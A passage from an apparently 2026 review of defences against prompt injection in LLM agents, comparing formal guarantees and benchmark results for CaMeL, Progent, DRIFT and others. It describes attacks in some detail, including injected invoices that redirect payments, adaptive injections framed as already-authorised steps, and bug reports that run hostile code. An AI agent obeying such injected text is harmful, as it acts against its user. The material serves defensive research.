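*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) addresses this kind of hijacking with relative integrity, which compares the sequences of trusted inputs and actions in different runs of an agent. If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different sequences, something else, normally the attacker's text, has changed the agent's behaviour. Relative integrity then requires that the reference agent be able to produce each sequence from the same trusted inputs, though it may read different untrusted text. Because the order of inputs and actions matters, an attack that delays a payment until after Alice has typed "cancel" violates relative integrity.

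Suppose Alice asks her assistant to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the email also makes the assistant send a second payment or delete a message, relative integrity fails, because no invoice would make the reference agent do either. But if the email makes the assistant pay someone else instead of Bob, relative integrity holds, because the reference agent would pay that person if the invoice named him. Alice still needs her list of approved payees to prevent that payment.

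An agent can have relative security or relative integrity without the other. If an attacker tricks an assistant into sending Alice's calendar twice, the assistant reveals nothing new but takes an action that nobody requested, so it has relative security but not relative integrity. In EchoLeak, Copilot disclosed private data through the kind of image it already put in its answers, so it had relative integrity but not relative security.

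The two properties together can still miss an attack, so Dongol adds relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. In the example, a support desk's model checks customers' credentials. An honest check accepts a given text for at most one valid credential, but an injection can make the model accept the same text for any customer. The reference agent could have opened any one customer's account if given the right credential, but it could not have opened two customers' accounts with the same text, so relative robustness fails.

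The fence theorem extends to both new properties, so a fence that covers the payment tool also stops payments that nobody requested. But Alice wants the assistant to read an invoice and then pay it, and the fence would block that payment too. She could approve each exact payment instead. Dongol proves that approving the exact text of an email is relatively secure against attackers who cannot measure timing, provided the model does not obey injections forever.

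A monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and cannot do anything either. A designer must therefore check separately that the agent can still finish its tasks. Adding restrictions can also make a relatively secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan emails the stranger some private information, and an injection sends the same information through a web request. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent also discloses that information. If Alice revokes the email tool, the reference agent no longer discloses it, and the web request counts as a leak.

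### Other formal guarantees

Costa and colleagues guarantee that FIDES satisfies explicit secrecy, which ignores what an attacker can infer from which steps the agent chooses. Explicit secrecy therefore allows an agent to send a public 1 or 0 depending on Alice's private notes, which relative security forbids. It also forbids the intended calendar reply, which relative security allows. It assumes a deterministic model and doesn't cover timing or the length of network messages. But FIDES does not need a fixed plan, so its guarantee covers agents that the fence theorem excludes.

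Garby and colleagues say that FIDES has a noninterference theorem for its particular agent loop, but Costa and colleagues, who designed FIDES, claim only explicit secrecy. Garby and colleagues also note that CaMeL has no comparable theorem and that its designers call formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work.

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents. It comes with a proof that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference, including agents whose model writes and runs new code. Because models answer partly at random, the theorem concerns the probabilities of different results. It doesn't rule out leaking information through whether a program finishes. The proofs are written in the proof assistant Lean and apply to the same code that calls the model when an agent runs.

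LLMbda has an explicit command for trusting a piece of untrusted data. A second theorem shows that using the command does not weaken the protection of secrets. As with declassification, someone still has to decide where each task needs the command, but a reviewer can find every use of it in the program.

Other papers claim weaker guarantees. *APPA* (2026) states that its rules for labelled data hold whatever the model does, but excludes timing channels and faulty external tools. *Agent libOS* does not claim noninterference. It also does not require a trusted plan, so it does not guarantee that untrusted text cannot redirect the agent. It can restrict a release to one exact message and recipient, but cannot control what the recipient does with the message.

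*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) offers a negative result and a positive one. Its first theorem is that if a learned classifier has only the text to go on, an attacker can always find text that the classifier has a non-zero probability of treating as a trusted instruction. The paper only sketches a proof, and the theorem is too broad, because a classifier that treated everything as data would never make this mistake, though it would be useless. Fei and colleagues proved a more informative bound, which relates the errors to how well an attacker can imitate genuine text.

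Their second theorem concerns a gate that accepts only a finite list of action types and checks each request with a fixed rule, σ. If the gate is correct and no action can bypass it, then no model output can make the system carry out an action for which

σ(action, arguments, context) = deny

This follows almost directly from the definition of the gate. It needs no fixed plan and no assumption about when the model follows instructions, so it applies even to an agent whose model chooses every call. But it guarantees only that the system follows σ. Bhattarai and Vu call this authorisation security and distinguish it from overall safety, because an attacker can still misuse a permitted action, for example by making a £400 payment when Alice's limit is £500.

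## How well do enforced designs work, what do they cost, and what gets through?

Even when a gate is proven to follow its rule, the rule may miss attacks or block some of Alice's ordinary work. Researchers estimate how often each happens by running agents on simulated tasks, with and without planted injections. Enforced designs have stopped most of the attacks in these tests, but they have also blocked much legitimate work, especially on tasks that change along the way.

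### What AgentDojo measures

Most published results come from AgentDojo, which simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel-booking service, and an office account with email, calendar and files. It contains 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases. In each case, a tool returns text containing the attacker's instruction.

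Researchers usually report three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, the share it completes during an attack, and the attack success rate. No single figure is enough, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero, and an agent can finish the user's task while also doing what the attacker wants.

The scoring can also be wrong. For one attack in the Slack suite, AgentDojo counts the attack as successful if the harmful tool call appears in the record of the run, even if the call didn't go through. Shi and colleagues found that this happened with calls Progent had blocked, and they corrected those results by hand.

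### Results from the designers

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. Narisetty and colleagues, who take these figures from CaMeL's designers, list only one setting for the comparison, OpenAI's o3 under attack, so the seven-point gap appears to come from the defence rather than a difference between models. They also report that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so the model would cost nearly three times as much to run.

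Shi and colleagues compared agents with and without Progent, using GPT-4o to run both and to write Progent's policies. With Progent, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without it. Progent also helped models that already resisted the attacks well, lowering the rate from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they wrote rules by hand using that knowledge, no attack succeeded.

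When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo either. But the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject a malicious address. In Anthropic's study, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that many users would do worse than the assumed reviewer.

### Why fixed attacks can mislead

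These results mostly come from attack texts written before the defence existed. Many model-level defences also had low attack success rates on such tests until researchers adapted the attacks to them.

A low attack success rate on a fixed test may be due to the model rather than the defence. Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5, with no defence, carried out only 0.3% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, so almost any defence added to that model would look perfect. In *AgentDyn* (2026), Li, Wen and colleagues think that developers have probably trained many newer models on this widely used attack. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted every attack in a selection of existing test cases, with or without a defence, but attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 17.5% of the time on newly generated cases.

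An attack's goal affects whether it gets through as much as its wording does. Xiang and colleagues point out that most test attacks try to trigger a fixed action very different from anything the user wants. A policy that permits only the tools a task needs can easily block these attacks. A real attacker might instead raise a requested payment from $100 to $1,000, which uses the same tool.

Fixed tests can also make a defence look more useful than it is. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a new plan partway through, so a design that never changes its plan fails few extra tasks. Li and colleagues add that the retrieved text in such tests rarely contains helpful instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. A defence can therefore ignore every instruction in that text and still complete the tasks.

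### Reproducing Progent's results

In a June 2026 study, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a weaker model and an attacker who knew the defence. The open model Qwen2.5-7B ran the agent and also wrote Progent's policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired each with every attack in its suite, and ran the experiment three times. They left out the travel suite because the model kept getting stuck in long loops.

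In their adaptive attack, they described the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, hoping the policy-writing model would permit it. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Suite | Attack success: no defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
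| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The banking results are the best evidence for Progent, because there it stopped nine tenths of the attacks without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. In the Slack suite, the agent completed less than half as many tasks with Progent as without it, so some attacks may have failed because the agent could do less.

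In the workspace suite, Progent halved the agent's usefulness and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded without it either. The researchers checked that the injections reached the model and that the model could achieve three of the six attack goals when asked directly. On tasks such as summarising a day's appointments, the model read the injected instruction but did not follow it, and answered the user's question.

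The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one. Narisetty and colleagues think its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey, and that this outweighed any effect on the policy. The 2.6% success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Shi and colleagues had tried three adaptive attacks, one of them automated, and attack success rose only slightly.

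Progent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task, since it wrote a policy for each task and reconsidered it after each tool call. This figure isn't comparable with CaMeL's token count, because calls vary in length.

The study is small and not peer-reviewed. Its three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks, so they provide little evidence about other tasks. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one handwritten adaptive attack, and no attack that used only tools the agent already had permission to use. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle as Progent, but they report Progent's drawbacks plainly and do not claim to have shown that it would withstand a stronger attack.

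### Letting the attacker revise his text

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with an automated attacker. The attacker writes an injection and revises it over six rounds for each target, and its only feedback is whether the injection worked. It is not told which defence is in use, so it is weaker than the attacker in the standard threat model.

On AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o-mini, this attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent and 7.7% against Progent. PIGuard, an injection detector, blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the revised ones. A reworded attack can succeed against Progent only if it changes the policy or achieves its goal through calls the policy already permits.

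DRIFT, another defence in the test, writes a plan and restrictions from the user's request, then relies on a language model to judge instructions that appear while the agent is working. Revising the attacks more than doubled their success rate against DRIFT, from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the rates stayed low.

CaMeL gave the strongest protection overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues argue that, if the policy is correct, rewording an attack is not enough to defeat CaMeL or ROPE, a newer system that permits a sensitive argument only if its value comes from the user. Progent and ROPE lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points, while DRIFT lowered it by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and about 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the researchers had helped design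 ROPE and DRIFT, so the test was not independent for those two systems. It did not include FIDES.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text:

- In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, such as a new address for an account.
- In a parameter-open task, the user gives the action but leaves some details to a file or message, as in "pay this bill".
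- In an action-open task, the user lets the text determine the action, as in "do everything on this to-do list".

On undefended GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the other two groups. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, the attack succeeded in at most 11% of cases in every group. For many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read data, so an injection could not make the agent send a payment or a message. The same restriction would stop the agent from completing any item on the to-do list that required more than reading.

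*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But recognising a secret in an answer is much easier than deciding whether an agent should pay an invoice.

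### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDyn tests agents on tasks they cannot fully plan in advance. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands, with 560 security cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and give the agent more tools. The table shows the results for three models that are now old.

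| Model | Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Progent | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DRIFT | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 60.0% | 11.9% |
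| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Progent | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DRIFT | 33.3% | 3.1% |

No attacks succeeded against CaMeL in this benchmark, but the agent also completed no tasks, so the result isn't evidence of security. The agent wrote a program from the user's request, and no program written that way could be correct in this benchmark. Progent can update its policy, but it had trouble choosing permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool.

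AgentDyn may overstate the loss of usefulness for a product whose user is present to approve actions. The agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to complete every task without asking. A design that relies on user approval for unusual steps therefore could not get that approval. The benchmark also uses a fixed set of attacks, which the researchers say are weak against the newest models, so it is better evidence about usefulness than about security.

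With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, 0% on AgentDyn, and 27.5% on the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, so results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On those new cases, CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove injected instructions, allowed 7.5% of attacks but let the agent complete 90% of its tasks. The percentages reported for these cases are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests there were about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL and PromptArmor differed by only two successful attacks, too few to say which was safer.

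The loss from using Progent varies just as widely. Its designers found almost none, Ma and colleagues found up to seven points, Narisetty and colleagues found 18, and Li and colleagues found 47 with GPT-4o. These studies used different models to write the policies and gave the agents different tasks and numbers of tools, so a developer can't assume that a loss reported in a paper will apply to another product.

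Coding agents that work through a command line are harder to restrict with a policy on tool calls. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents whose only tool runs typed commands, and attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, as judged by a language model. A policy can easily distinguish `send_money` from `read_file`, but these agents use the same tool for harmless and harmful actions, so operating-system limits on files and connections suit them better.

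### False text shown to the user

Even if every check works and no tool call breaks a rule, the stranger's email can still affect the summary that Alice reads, and she may act on something false. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm, and Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not address it either.

Shi and colleagues also removed two attacks from AgentDojo that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, so Progent's 1.0% does not cover them. They argue that an attacker who controls the information doesn't need an injection, because he can change the information itself, which would mislead a person too. Their argument is convincing if he controls the whole page. But if he can write only one review among fifty, a careful reader would give it little weight, while a hijacked model might choose a hotel based on that review alone.

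Alice's harness can reduce the danger by copying important details, such as the sender's address and the account number, directly from the original email and displaying them beside the summary. This is enforcement, because the model cannot alter what the harness copies. It guarantees only that Alice can see the details, not that she will notice a problem or that the email is true. Asking the model to quote its sources, or asking a second model to compare the summary with the email, is guidance. These checks would catch some ordinary errors, but an attacker may be able to influence both models.

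### Harmful use of permitted actions

An agent can also do harm with a tool it is supposed to use. An attacker might change the amount of a payment or the condition for making it. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to book a hike if tomorrow is dry and cinema tickets if it rains. The policy has to permit both bookings, so an attacker who falsifies the forecast can determine which one the agent makes.

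Alice could have the harness compare each invoice with the orders in her accounting system and refuse any payment whose supplier and amount don't match an order. This is enforcement as long as the assistant cannot create or edit the orders. Telling the assistant to make the same comparison would be guidance. The enforced check would stop a false £400 invoice that her £500 cap allows, but it would also refuse a genuine bill for an emergency repair that nobody had entered as an order.

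Alice could also have the bank hold each payment for a day and notify her through a channel the assistant cannot use. The bank enforces the delay, but it helps only if she reads the notice and cancels bad payments. For the hike, the harness could accept the forecast only from a weather service she trusts. That prevents a stranger's web page from determining the branch, though the forecast may still be wrong.

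Narisetty and colleagues say the next step is to test attacks that stay within the agent's existing permissions. These attacks would be harder for enforced designs to stop than most of AgentDojo's, because blocking an unfamiliar tool would not prevent them.

### Acting on a stranger's message

Sometimes the user wants a stranger's text to influence what the agent does. In an example from Narisetty and colleagues, the agent has to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. A design that kept the email from influencing the agent's choice of action would defeat the purpose of the task. They call this the deepest open problem for these designs, because nobody has a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

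The usual answer is to have the harness hold the calendar entry until Alice approves it. This is enforcement, but it brings back the problem of approval fatigue if many requests arrive each day.

Another approach is to limit the action to something that would be safe to let the stranger do himself. Alice could let the assistant create tentative entries that invite nobody, reveal nothing about her other appointments and expire unless she confirms them. The calendar service can enforce all these limits. A hostile email might then clutter her calendar, but it could not cancel a meeting or send her schedule to anyone. Telling the assistant what a real meeting request looks like would help keep out most of the clutter, but as guidance, not an enforced limit.

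This works well for meetings because a tentative entry does little harm, but it doesn't work for a message asking Alice to pay a new supplier. No version of sending the money is harmless, so she still has to check the new account by phone before paying.

### A bug report that runs hostile code

Xiang and colleagues describe a developer who asks a coding agent to look into a bug report and suggest a fix. The report contains steps for reproducing the bug, one of which downloads and runs a program that could steal passwords or alter the project. Following such steps is an ordinary part of the job, so the attack can work while the agent does what the developer asked. Xiang and colleagues note that human programmers make the same mistake.

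A sandbox is the most useful addition. The harness can run the steps in a disposable copy of the project, without credentials or open network access. The harness enforces these limits, so they work even if the agent is convinced that the program is harmless.

The fix still has to leave the sandbox, and a hostile program might have altered it, so the project should refuse changes until a person has approved them. The project can enforce the approval requirement, but the reviewer still has to find any harmful code. Telling the agent to inspect downloaded programs before running them and asking a second model to review the fix are both guidance. They are worth having because a sandbox doesn't improve the quality of the code.

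### Do useful agents need the access these designs remove?

People want agents that can handle surprises, which often means using a new tool or following an instruction from someone else. If a defence blocks this, the agent may be safe mainly because it does so little. The results on AgentDyn support this serious objection, and Li and colleagues conclude that almost all current defences are either insecure or too restrictive for real use.

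They suggest that training may be a more practical approach. The specially trained model Meta SecAlign completed 55% of AgentDyn's tasks, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. But those attacks were fixed. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, an adaptive attack on the same family of models succeeded 96% of the time. Alice might accept that risk for an agent that plans shopping trips, but she would be unwise to accept it for one that can send her contracts to anyone.

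A simple calculation shows when an enforced design is worth its cost. Let u₀ and u₁ be the shares of tasks completed without and with the defence, a₀ and a₁ the corresponding attack success rates, v the value of a completed task, q the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, and L the loss from a successful attack. Ignoring the cost of extra computing, the defence pays for itself if

q(a₀ − a₁)L > (u₀ − u₁)v

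With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by 46.7 percentage points and the attack success rate by 36.1 points. If a completed task is worth £1 to Alice and the assistant meets an attack in one task out of 10,000, Progent is worthwhile only if a successful attack would cost her more than about £12,900. If every attack succeeded without Progent and none succeeded with it, the threshold would still be about £4,700. It would be £700 for a design that stopped all the same attacks but reduced task completion by only seven points.

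The chance of an attack is a guess, and it would be much higher if an attacker singled Alice out. But the calculation suggests adding her list of payees and daily cap first, because they take little work and sharply reduce what she can lose through payments. Once they are in place, a design that blocks half her tasks would be hard to justify for payments alone. It might still make sense for an assistant that handles confidential contracts, because she can't limit the damage from a leak in the same way.

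The objection is also weaker for some tasks. An agent that files invoices or changes addresses needs few tools and seldom has to change its plan. On Narisetty and colleagues' banking tasks, Progent stopped most of the attacks with no measurable drawback. An agent investigating a software fault, however, may need files and programs that nobody could have listed in advance. Giving both agents the same broad permissions would put the invoices at unnecessary risk, because only the investigation needs those permissions.

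Xiang and colleagues would leave some security decisions to models or people, but they still see value in enforcement. It determines what those decision makers see and what they may allow, and it records which rule or judgement led to each action, so a developer can find and correct the faulty decision after an incident. This answers the objection only if people can make the remaining decisions without being overwhelmed. AgentDyn doesn't measure how much lost work a few well-chosen questions would recover, because its agents were instructed not to ask any.
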